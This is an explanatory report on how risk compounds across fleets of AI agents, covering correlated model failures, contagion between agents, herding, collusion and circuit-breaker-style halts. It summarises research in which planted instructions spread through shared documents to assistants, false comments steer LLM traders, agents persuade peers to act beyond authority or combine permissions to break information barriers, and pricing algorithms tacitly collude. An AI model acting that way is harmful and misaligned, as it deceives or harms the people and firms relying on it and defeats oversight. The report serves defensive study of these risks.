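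Insurance may not cover losses from a fault that many agents share. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on just three model providers, so a fault at one of them could produce claims from many customers at once. They call for models of this accumulated risk and recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from failures at a policyholder's model provider. If insurers follow that advice, policyholders would bear those losses themselves.

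### Joint failures across 67 models

If different models rarely failed on the same task, the company could lower the floor by using several of them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen tested how often models fail together by giving mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. The models ranged from leading systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 had a recorded answer for 330 of the problems.

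All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, a joint failure rate of 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, it would have been practically impossible for all of them to miss even one of the same problems, since the best model alone answered about 84% correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because there were only 17 such problems.

Some joint failure is expected because hard problems are hard for every model. Chen therefore measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated, and used a standard statistical model to predict how often all 67 would fail together. The prediction was 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. In a simpler version of the calculation, the gap grew with the number of models, from none for pairs to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis mistakenly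 put the gap at a factor of 32 because it used the wrong kind of correlation.

Correlations between pairs cannot determine the joint failure rate of a larger group. Suppose three agents each fail 10% of the time, and each pair fails together 1% of the time, so every pair looks independent. If all three are independent, they fail together 0.1% of the time. But the same figures fit a group in which, whenever any two agents fail, the third does too, so all three fail together 1% of the time. Someone who studied only pairs could not tell these groups apart, although the second is ten times as likely to fail completely. The variance formula has the same limitation because its ρ describes pairs, so it gives the day-to-day spread correctly but not the chance of a total failure.

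The type of question also mattered. Chen analysed 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that all 52 models with complete results got wrong. When models had to answer 79 of the science questions without seeing the options, they all got the same 10 wrong. Guessing explains part of the difference, because when dozens of models choose from a short list, one will often be right by luck. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same five. Purchasing agents write emails and negotiate terms, so their work looks more like the open-ended tasks, where joint failures were more common.

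There are several reasons not to apply the 5.2% directly to a group of agents. The models answered isolated questions and took no actions. An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure, because every model would be marked wrong. Chen counted a problem as a joint failure even if the models gave 67 different wrong answers. In a company, a supervisor who saw agents read the same invoice in different ways would know that something was wrong. A forgery that all the agents misread in the same way would be more dangerous.

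### AI traders in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied models that act on a shared environment. They first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap and measured how closely the rest matched between each pair of models.

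The more capable the two models were on general tests, the more alike they behaved. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Averaging over many models could reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour only from 0.021 to about 0.010, which means that ρ in the variance formula was close to 0.5.

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. The researchers next simulated a market in which an asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each simulation combined copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents had accurate information, and responding to it in the same way helped.

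The result reversed when all the agents received the same false information. In every round, the researchers gave each agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower figure. When only language models traded, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

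A purchasing company could face something similar if all its agents relied on one price database that an attacker had altered. The simulation is an extreme case, though, because the false comments were unanimous, every agent saw them in every round, and they included instructions on how to trade. The researchers ran each of these conditions only three times, in a simplified market with a single asset.

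### Does it help to use several models?

Ross and colleagues argue that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour, because capable models from different companies resemble one another more than weak models from the same company do. This appears to contradict Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit shared dependence.

Their evidence on providers is thin, however. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models studied came from that list, only three of their 21 pairs shared a provider, which is too few to show that a shared provider makes no difference. The link with capability is stronger but may have a simpler explanation, since weak models may behave more erratically and so match any other model less closely. None of the market simulations mixed language models from different companies, so the study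 did not directly test whether mixing them helps.

In a separate comparison of 15 models from nine providers, Chen found that errors were slightly more correlated between models from the same provider than between models from different ones. On a mixture of easier tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a provider and 0.46 across providers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing only one model from each provider did not remove the excess of joint failures. Using different providers therefore seems to reduce the correlation a little but leave most of it.

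The theory in Ross and colleagues' appendix is consistent with this. It divides the part of an agent's behaviour that does not respond to the price gap into three components: one shared with its model family, one shared with every agent in the same situation, and one unique to the agent. Mixing model families reduces the effect of the first component but not the second. For example, an altered price database would mislead agents from ten providers as easily as agents from one.

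The purchasing company can estimate how much it would gain by dividing its 100 agents equally among several models. Suppose each model has a 0.5% daily chance of a fault that makes all the agents using it fail, and each agent's overall risk stays at 1%. The table shows the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days, first if the models' faults are unrelated and then if half of each model's fault risk comes from a cause that affects all the models.

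| Number of models | Failures, unrelated faults | Failures, half the fault risk common to all models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 50 | 51 |
| 4 | 26 | 44 |
| 10 | 12 | 34 |

Adding a second model hardly changes the result, even when the two models' faults are unrelated, because failures then occur on twice as many days but affect half as many agents each time. The second model helps only in the rarest cases. If its faults are unrelated to the first's, it cuts the average number of failures over the worst 0.1% of days from 100 to about 53. Using ten models reduces the expected shortfall by more than three-quarters if their faults are unrelated, but only by about a third if half the risk is common to all ten.

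Given these figures, the disagreement looks smaller than it did at first. Nagaraj and Lee are right that a shared model creates risk that adding more agents cannot dilute, and Ross and colleagues are right that changing providers does not remove other common causes. Nagaraj and Lee also show that a floor on the risk can remain even when every agent runs on a different model, if the agents influence one another more strongly in a crisis. The company should therefore vary its agents' sources of information as well as their models.

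Variety also has a drawback if the additional models are worse. Chen took every group of three from the 15 models and let each group answer by majority vote. On the harder test, the groups scored on average 10 percentage points below their best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were similarly good, a varied group scored about 3 points higher than repeated answers from the best model. The purchasing agents don't vote on each payment, but a similar trade-off applies. If a second model failed on 2% of days instead of 1%, moving half the agents to it would raise the expected number of failures from 1 to 1.5 a day.

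Before paying for a second model, the company could give both models the same test invoices and count how many fool both. This number can't be calculated from the models' separate scores. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of invoices fool both, the company would need to test about 600 and find none that do. The result would apply only to the kinds of forgery in the test.

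## How does risk grow when agents influence one another?

Two agents may both accept a forged invoice because they share a weakness, but one of them can also mislead the other. If a purchasing agent records a fraudster's bank details as verified, any agent that reads the record may pay that account, even if it would have caught the forgery on its own. The methods epidemiologists use for disease can estimate how far such a fault will spread.

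### Contagion

Let R be the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. A compromised agent here may be under an attacker's control or may simply be acting on a false belief. Suppose each purchasing agent exchanges information with 20 others, and each contact has a 4% chance of passing on the fault. R is then 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise another 0.64, and so on. The average outbreak is

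1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) = 5 agents.

About 44% of these outbreaks stop with the first agent, and the rest reach about eight agents on average.

If the chance of transmission rises to 6%, R is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. Each round of the outbreak is larger on average than the last, until few new agents remain. In the version of this model that Nagaraj and Lee use, the share S of a large group that a major outbreak reaches satisfies

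S = 1 − e^(−RS).

A major outbreak reaches 31% of the group when R is 1.2 and 80% when R is 2. When R is 1.2, about 69% of outbreaks die out early. Halving each agent's contacts to 10 would lower R from 1.2 to 0.6 and reduce the average outbreak to 2.5 agents.

These results apply to a large group with random links, where each contact transmits the fault independently and nobody intervenes. In a group of only 100, outbreaks will be somewhat smaller because compromised agents keep contacting the same agents.

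The independence assumption is doubtful when all the agents run on one model, since a forgery that gets past one will probably get past the next. In the extreme case, 4% of faults would spread at every contact and the other 96% at none. R would still be 0.8 and the average outbreak would still be about five agents, but one outbreak in 25 would reach all 100.

The 4% figure also depends on how long an agent stays compromised. Suppose each contact has a 1% chance of passing on the fault each day. If the company takes four days on average to find and reset a compromised agent, R is 20 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.8. If it takes six days, R is 1.2. Faster detection can therefore keep an outbreak small even if the agents are no harder to fool.

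A company can also divide its agents into separate blocks. Nagaraj and Lee show that with m equal blocks, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach at most S/m of the group. When R is 2, four blocks reduce the maximum from 80% to 20%. An attacker can get around this limit by starting an outbreak in every block. Nagaraj and Lee's calculation assumes that agents keep as many contacts as before, all within their own block. If the company instead cut the links between four blocks without replacing them, each agent would lose about three-quarters of its contacts, and R would fall from 2 to about 0.5.

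### Agents with many contacts

Real networks are rarely so even. A few agents often have far more contacts than the rest, and the average number of contacts then understates the danger. Suppose one agent in ten has 65 contacts and the others have 15 each, so the average is still 20. A fault that travels along a random link is more likely to reach a well-connected agent, because more links lead there. The agents it reaches have about 31 contacts on average, including the one that passed on the fault. With a 4% chance of transmission to each of the other 30, R is about 1.2 instead of 0.8.

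In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread between agents in two software frameworks where a central agent directs several workers. An error that started with the central agent spread to all the others, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

An AI monitor can become a central agent of this kind. If the purchasing company's monitor sends advice to all 100 agents, one error can reach them all. The monitor would be safer if it could read everything but send only alarms and stop orders.

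### Experiments on spreading errors

Xie and colleagues also tested how far an ordinary mistake would spread in six frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted another agent as affected if it relied on the notice in its own work. In five of the six frameworks, the error eventually reached every agent, including in some groups with agents assigned to review the work.

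They summarise the condition for growth as

βρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the chance that a message passes on the error in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error. The term ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected, and it equals 20 if every agent has 20 contacts. In the fitted networks, δ was never above 2.5% per round, so the agents rarely corrected themselves, and it probably would not have worked for a supervisor to wait for them to notice the mistake.

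The notice spread more easily because it was part of the first agent's instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim into the agents' messages, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings, but in 47% in one setting. Where an error enters and how credible it looks therefore matter as much as the connections between agents. Xie and colleagues also built a layer that checks individual claims before passing messages on, and report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

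Errors can also accumulate when no agent does anything obviously wrong. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might seem acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less, but any steady loss still compounds.

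A fault can spread between agents that do not communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes 36 simulated workplaces and households of 3 to 12 people, each of whom had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but their users exchanged documents and asked the assistants to read and write them. Researchers placed harmful instructions in one document. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and passed through up to eight successive handovers.

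The researchers had tuned the attack to each model in advance, and it relied on the assistants being able to send documents to an outside service, which strict limits on outgoing connections would prevent. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical rate. Even so, a company that listed only the messages between its agents would have found no links between them in these simulations.

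### Persuasion as a second route

A compromised agent may exploit a technical link, such as a shared password, or it may simply ask a colleague to do something and make the request look authorised. The second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a separate network with its own contacts and its own chance of success, and add the two together:

R = (technical contacts × chance of transmission) + (agents it can address × chance of persuasion).

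In one example, the technical part is 0.8 and the persuasion part is 0.4. Spread through either one alone would die out because each is below 1, but together they total 1.2, enough for a major outbreak to reach 31% of the group. A security team that examined only passwords and shared tools would measure 0.8 and wrongly conclude that the group was safe.

For the same reason, cutting technical links is not enough. If the company isolated its agents' accounts in four blocks but let every agent write to every other, agents could still persuade one another across blocks. Once the persuasion part alone exceeded 1, a major outbreak could spread through the whole company, however many blocks there were.

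Adding the two parts rests on the debatable assumption that an agent persuaded to do something harmful can then spread the problem by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasion, whether the outbreak grows depends on the larger of the two parts. In the example that is 0.8, so the outbreak would stay small. Nagaraj and Lee think that agents sharing a workspace can usually spread the problem by both routes, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. They recommend the sum, which is the more cautious choice.

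Persuasion between agents also needs different controls. An agent should be able to distinguish its principal's instructions from text written by another agent, and another agent's request should not carry the principal's permissions. The company can limit which agents may address one another. For example, an agent that buys packaging has little reason to instruct one that buys steel.

### Copying without compromise

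Agents can also make one another worse when none of them is compromised. Suppose each purchasing agent would overpay by $100 on a typical order if it worked alone. It also looks at what the others have recently paid, and adds half of their average overpayment to its own. If x is the average overpayment, a is the part that agents would make alone and b is the share they copy, then

x = a + bx, so x = a/(1 − b).

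With a = $100 and b = 0.5, the overpayment rises from $100 to $150, then $175, and levels off at x = $200. With b = 0.9, it would level off at $1,000.

The doubling depends on each agent adding copied error to its own. If each agent instead averaged its own judgement with everyone else's, so that x = (1 − b)a + bx, then x would equal a for any b below 1. Copying would then make the agents more alike without increasing the average error. A supervisor therefore needs to know how agents use what they see, as well as how closely they attend to it.

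Nagaraj and Lee's model uses the additive form, which multiplies average harm per agent, including the part due to a shared model, by 1/(1 − b). At b = 0.5, the floor that a shared model leaves doubles. A constant b only enlarges risks that already exist. If a large group has no common cause of failure, its average harm rises but remains predictable.

If agents copy one another more in a crisis, their errors can rise together even when they share no model or tools. In one illustration, each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 by itself. The strength of copying, b, is 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.6 in a crisis, which occurs 3% of the time. Average harm is then 0.167 on ordinary days and 0.375 in a crisis. Expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst 5% of cases, is 0.292, compared with an overall average of 0.173. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested whether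 agents copy more under stress.

### How much do agents copy?

The largest experiment suggests that agents copy one another a great deal. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known study of how people choose music. The researchers created 48 new songs and asked agents to pick four titles, read the lyrics and decide whether to recommend each one. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents chose independently, while another 16 groups of 720 agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In half of those 16 groups, the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list.

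The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations moved from those of the independent agents. With counts alone, the average shift was about nine times that in the original human study, and with popular songs listed first, about four times. The first 30 agents' choices in a group generally predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The groups were also less able than people to correct a bad start.

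More capable models copied less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs appeared first. But Ross and colleagues found that more capable traders behaved more alike, which complicates the choice of model. A more capable model may copy other agents less and still reach the same wrong answer independently.

Comparisons with people are rough, since the people heard the songs and the agents only read the lyrics. Nagaraj and Lee also report an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of financial professionals with language models, and found that the models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The agents in that study had evidence with stated probabilities, while a song recommendation has no right answer. If that explains the difference, purchasing agents may copy little when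 they compare prices and much more when they judge whether an unknown supplier seems reliable.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a more basic objection. An earlier herding experiment showed a single model a summary of other agents' answers, and leading models recognised what the test was about. When the paper's researchers redesigned the experiment as a discussion in which agents had to infer one another's opinions, herding shrank considerably and in some cases disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their counts came from real earlier choices. But they still displayed the counts openly, so their results apply best to agents that see rankings, ratings or vote totals.

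How much agents conform also depends on the model and its instructions. In a simulated stock market, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found a significant herding tendency in only one of four models. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 55–65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents, with no trend by group size, but the dissenting agents were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Hansen and Lee's agents followed the crowd more when they were guided to maximise profit. A company can therefore change how much its agents copy one another by rewriting a prompt, perhaps without meaning to.

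### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Contagion and copying both start with an error, but a group can also do harm when every agent is working as designed. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour "emergent" when it arises from how a system's parts interact and cannot be deduced from the parts alone. They argue that good behaviour by each component does not guarantee a good result, so someone has to judge the whole system against its purpose. Their examples, such as trading agents that herd or tacitly collude in an electricity market, are constructed scenarios rather than measurements.

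Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into three kinds according to what the agents want and whether they ought to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. In one experiment, researchers trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training. Each model followed a sensible rule, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault. Similarly, two purchasing agents could each leave an urgent order for the other to place.

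**Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared fishing grounds, pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In the purchasing company, agents with separate departmental budgets might bid against one another for the same scarce part.

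**Collusion** is cooperation that people do not want, usually at someone else's expense. Many German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. A 2020 working paper, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. This suggests that the algorithms learned not to undercut one another, but the evidence comes from prices and does not show that they communicated. The algorithms were much simpler than today's agents. The purchasing company would face the same danger if its agents and its suppliers' agents settled into a pattern of high prices.

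The distinction affects what a supervisor should do. A shared rule about who places an order may end miscoordination, but agents in conflict would still have a reason to break it. Better communication helps with miscoordination but may make collusion easier.

### What a supervisor needs to measure

Testing an agent alone measures only part of the risk. Suppose each of the 100 purchasing agents has a 1% chance of failing by itself on a given day, and R is 0.8. The company should then expect up to five failures a day, not the one it would expect from testing each agent alone. Halving the error rate would reduce the five to 2.5. Halving the agents' contacts would lower R to 0.4 and reduce the five to about 1.7, so it would be the better choice if the agents could still do their work.

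The company therefore also needs a map of its agents' links, including shared databases and documents as well as messages. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the paths a fault could travel from the cases in which another agent adopts it. The map shows only the paths. To measure adoption, the company could place harmless false statements in a test copy of its system and count how many agents rely on them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) sets out a similar design for chains of two and three agents, in which researchers evaluate each agent's output separately to see where agents pass an error on and where they correct it.

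Copying should be tested separately, by having an agent answer the same question with and without seeing what others decided. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model sees seven peers give the same wrong answer before it responds. People in the classic version of this experiment conformed about 32% of the time. The purchasing company could use past supplier decisions instead of quiz questions. It could then repeat the test with less time or conflicting evidence to see whether copying increases.

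None of these numbers will be exact. If the true chance of transmission is about 5%, the company would need roughly 1,800 independent trials to estimate it to within one percentage point. With 20 contacts, even that estimate would only place R between 0.8 and 1.2. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* adds that R has to be estimated for each deployment, because shared causes and repeated contacts can shift the threshold. Leaving a margin may be easier than measuring so precisely. For example, with 10 contacts per agent, R would stay below 1 at any transmission rate under 10%.

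## Which agents should be stopped when only the combination is dangerous?

Two agents can break a rule together while each stays within its own permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a financial firm with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier, a rule that keeps confidential information about pending deals from the people who trade. The advisory agent reads data about a deal, as its job allows, and then delegates a task to the trading agent. If the reply contains information related to the same deal, the advisory agent holds material from both sides of the barrier.

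A supervisor who checked each agent's history separately would find nothing to block. Kaptein and colleagues therefore have the checking engine keep one ledger for all the agents. For each task, it records how sensitive the data read so far are, which barriers the task has touched, and which agent delegated work to which. Once the ledger shows that an agent has read data from one side of a barrier, any action involving the other side scores 1, meaning a certain violation.

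The engine updates this ledger when a step finishes, so agents that act at the same moment could all pass a check against an out-of-date record. Suppose six purchasing agents each send $9,000 to a supplier with a $50,000 limit. If the engine checks all six payments before it records any of them, $54,000 leaves the company. The engine could prevent this by recording each payment when it approves it and deleting the entry if the payment fails.

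*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested how eight leading models behave when they can't see across departments. Its 200 workflows involved 17 agents in seven parts of an organisation, and each agent knew only its own department's rules. When harmless pieces of data could be combined to infer something sensitive, the models committed violations in 15–85% of cases. The researchers designed 160 of the 200 workflows to invite a violation, so these rates don't show how often the opportunity arises in ordinary work.

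Even a complete ledger does not reveal some violations. Suppose an agent has seen one supplier's confidential bid and must not let it influence an order from another supplier. The order looks the same whether or not the agent used the bid. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this kind. To detect them, the company would have to accept some false alarms or compare several runs, for instance by repeating the task with a different bid and checking whether the order changes.

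### Responsibility and removal

Once the supervisor finds a dangerous combination, it must decide which agent to stop. Suppose agent A in the purchasing company creates supplier records, B approves payments and C files reports. A could invent a supplier but not pay it, and B could approve a bad invoice from a real supplier. Together they could invent a supplier and pay it. The company puts the risk at 1 for A or B alone and 10 for the two together, while C adds no risk, alone or in any group. The units could be thousands of dollars of expected shortfall per day.

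One way to compare the agents is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among the members of a group. Each agent's share is the risk it adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A adds 1 in the half of the orders where it joins before B, and 9 in the half where it joins after B, because the risk then rises from 1 to 10. A's share is therefore 5. B's share is also 5 and C's is 0, so the shares add up to the total risk of 10.

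The company could instead calculate how far the risk would fall if it removed each agent alone. Removing either A or B would cut the risk by 9, from 10 to 1, and removing C would change nothing. These cuts add up to 18, more than the total risk of 10, because removing either A or B breaks up the same combination.

A and B score the same on both measures. But suppose the company's limit is 2, A's work is worth 8 a day, and B's is worth 3. Stopping either one brings the risk within the limit, so the company should stop B, the less valuable agent.

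The agent with the largest share of the risk may even be the one to leave running. Suppose the company adds D, which approves payments just as B does and is also worth 3. The risk is 10 whenever A works with at least one approver, and 2 when B and D work without A. A adds 1 to the risk if it joins first, 9 if it joins after one approver, and 8 if it joins after both. These cases are equally likely, so A's share is their average, 6, and B and D have 2 each.

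| Agents stopped | Remaining risk | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B or D | 10 | 3 |
| B and D | 1 | 6 |

Stopping B and D is the cheapest way to meet the limit, although A's share is three times that of either. Testing removals one at a time would also miss this option, because stopping only B or only D achieves nothing. The company therefore has to compare groups of agents, and with 100 agents there are about 10³⁰ possible groups. If the ledger narrows the candidates to ten agents, there are only 1,024 groups to compare.

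Shapley shares are also hard to calculate for large groups, but random sampling can estimate them. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for simulated groups of language-model agents. It defines an extreme event as a moment when a measure of risk passes a threshold. It then gives each agent's actions shares of that risk and adds up the shares by agent, time or type of behaviour. In the first example above, sampling 400 random orderings of the agents would usually put A's share within 0.4 of the true value. The company would still need to find the risk of each combination it sampled, which is much easier in a simulation than in a working business.

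The company may not need to stop any agent. The purchasing manager could personally approve payments to suppliers that A had created, leaving B and D to handle the rest. If this removed the danger of the combination, only the agents' separate risks would remain. With A and B alone, these would total 2, just within the limit, and the company would lose only some of the manager's time.

These figures assume that the remaining agents behave as before. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines agents that share infrastructure and can technically change resources assigned to another agent. One of its research questions is whether blocking such a change protects the other agent, or whether the blocked agent can do the same harm through actions within its own authority. After stopping B, the company should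 therefore measure the risk again instead of assuming that it has fallen to 1.

### One shield or several

A shield, the automatic filter that replaces an agent's unsafe actions, can also filter combinations of actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compared one joint shield for all agents with several "factored" shields that each cover part of the problem.

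The joint shield examines all the agents' proposed actions together. It intervenes only when the combination is unsafe, and then changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, suppose a blue robot and an orange robot are on adjacent squares. If blue stays and orange tries to move into blue's square, the shield makes orange stay too.

This principle limits interference but doesn't account for how much is lost by stopping each agent. With the four purchasing agents, it would stop A because that means stopping one agent instead of two, but the company would lose 8 instead of 6. The principle can also produce ties. If the two robots try to swap places, the shield could turn either one back, and the robot it turns back also receives a penalty during training.

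A joint shield quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each robot in the grid experiments has five possible actions, so two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. The shield must also consider every combination of positions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a joint shield for more than two robots on their maps.

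Each factored shield covers a block of squares and the robots in it. Before crossing a border, a robot must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it waits if either request is denied. The number of shields can grow with the map while each stays small.

On four maps with two robots each, robots without a shield still collided occasionally after training, while robots with either kind of shield never did. Waiting at borders made the factored version slightly slower, adding an average of 0.3 to 2 steps per journey. The researchers then tried two tasks with four agents, too many for a joint shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while agents with factored shields never collided. In the second task, however, the shielded agents earned lower rewards than the unshielded ones.

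Heavier penalties for collisions were a poor substitute. With a simple learning method, they did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two maps the robots learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on reaching their targets.

The purchasing company could give each supplier its own shield, which an agent would join when it began dealing with that supplier. The shield would detect if agent A created a supplier and agent B then tried to pay it. It would miss a danger spread over several suppliers, such as deposits to ten firms that secretly have the same owner. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided their maps by hand, and a company would likewise have to know where dangerous combinations could arise before it decided what each shield would cover.

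Some group rules need neither design. If a rule limits only the total owed to a supplier, a program can track that total however many agents there are. The exponential growth is a problem for rules that depend on exactly which agents do what.

### When to stop everyone

Sometimes the supervisor knows that a combination is dangerous but not which agents are part of it. Suppose an alarm suggests that some of the 100 purchasing agents are paying invented suppliers, and it would take an hour to find out which. Freezing all 100 for that hour would cost $5,000 in delayed work, but if the alarm is right, leaving them running could lose $1 million. Under the cost threshold used for a single payment, the company should freeze all the agents if the chance that the alarm is right exceeds 5,000 / 1,005,000, or about 0.5%. Once it has narrowed the suspects to ten, it can release the other 90.

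US stock exchanges have had this kind of halt since 1988, when they adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after share prices had fallen 22.6% in one day the previous October. It stops all trading after a steep fall in prices, without anyone having to identify the traders responsible. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from trading firms, describes how often the exchanges have had to change the thresholds that trigger it.

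The original thresholds for halting trading were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. By 1996 prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of just 4.5% halted the market for half an hour. After it reopened, prices fell to the second threshold, at about 7%, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%. That was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes.

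The current US thresholds date from 2012. China introduced its own circuit breaker, with much lower thresholds, in January 2016 (BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, 2016).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fall in the S&P 500 index | Rise or fall in the CSI 300 index |
| 15-minute halt | At 7%, and again at 13% | At 5% |
| Closure for the day | At 20% | At 7% |

The US thresholds went unused until March 2020, when the 7% halt took effect four times in the first weeks of the pandemic. On 16 March, the halt began one second after the market opened. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading as planned each time, but exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades made after the halts began.

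China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four days in January 2016. Prices fell 7% on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January. On the Thursday, the first halt came at about 9:42 and the market closed at about 10:00, only minutes after trading resumed (Shine, *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*). Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) puts the day's trading at 13 minutes, presumably leaving out the halt. The regulator suspended the mechanism that night. It concluded that the harm had outweighed the benefit, according to Lee and Shen's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

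### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

One explanation for China's experience is the "magnet effect". Traders who expect the market to close try to sell before it does, and their selling pushes prices towards the threshold at which it closes.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker to isolate the breaker's effect, as MIT Sloan explains. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supported this prediction.

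Studies of particular markets reached similar conclusions. In *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded that the halts on China's two trigger days failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. They also described a magnet effect near the thresholds. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that also had individual price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

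US evidence from March 2020 suggests that there was no magnet effect, in which traders hurry to trade before an expected halt. The MWCB Working Group noted that on 11 March the index fell 6.07%, then rose without reaching the 7% threshold for a halt. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed, to between 8.0% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the next threshold of 13%. The group concluded that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. It drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market did not approach. Research by WFE, an international trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the US halts.

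The working group's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a circuit-breaker threshold could speed up a fall in prices even if they never reach it. The evidence from the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) is more direct because it covers the moments before a trading halt, but WFE represents the exchanges that run the circuit breakers, so it may have an interest in defending them.

It is also unclear whether the US halts calmed the market, as the working group believed they did. SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the US securities regulator's order making the rules permanent, called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with trading after the halt, and volatility normally falls after the opening even without a halt. The regulator did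 find that the halts had not harmed the market.

The two countries' results can both be right. In China, only two percentage points separated a short pause from closure for the day, so traders had good reason to sell immediately after the pause. In the US, a market that had paused after falling 7% would pause again only if the fall reached 13%, and close for the day only if it reached 20%. The 1997 thresholds were close together, like China's, and the working group reports a belief that this and the prospect of closure may have added to the selling then too. But there have been very few halts anywhere, and those in China and the US differed in many ways besides their thresholds.

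### Thresholds and restarts for agents

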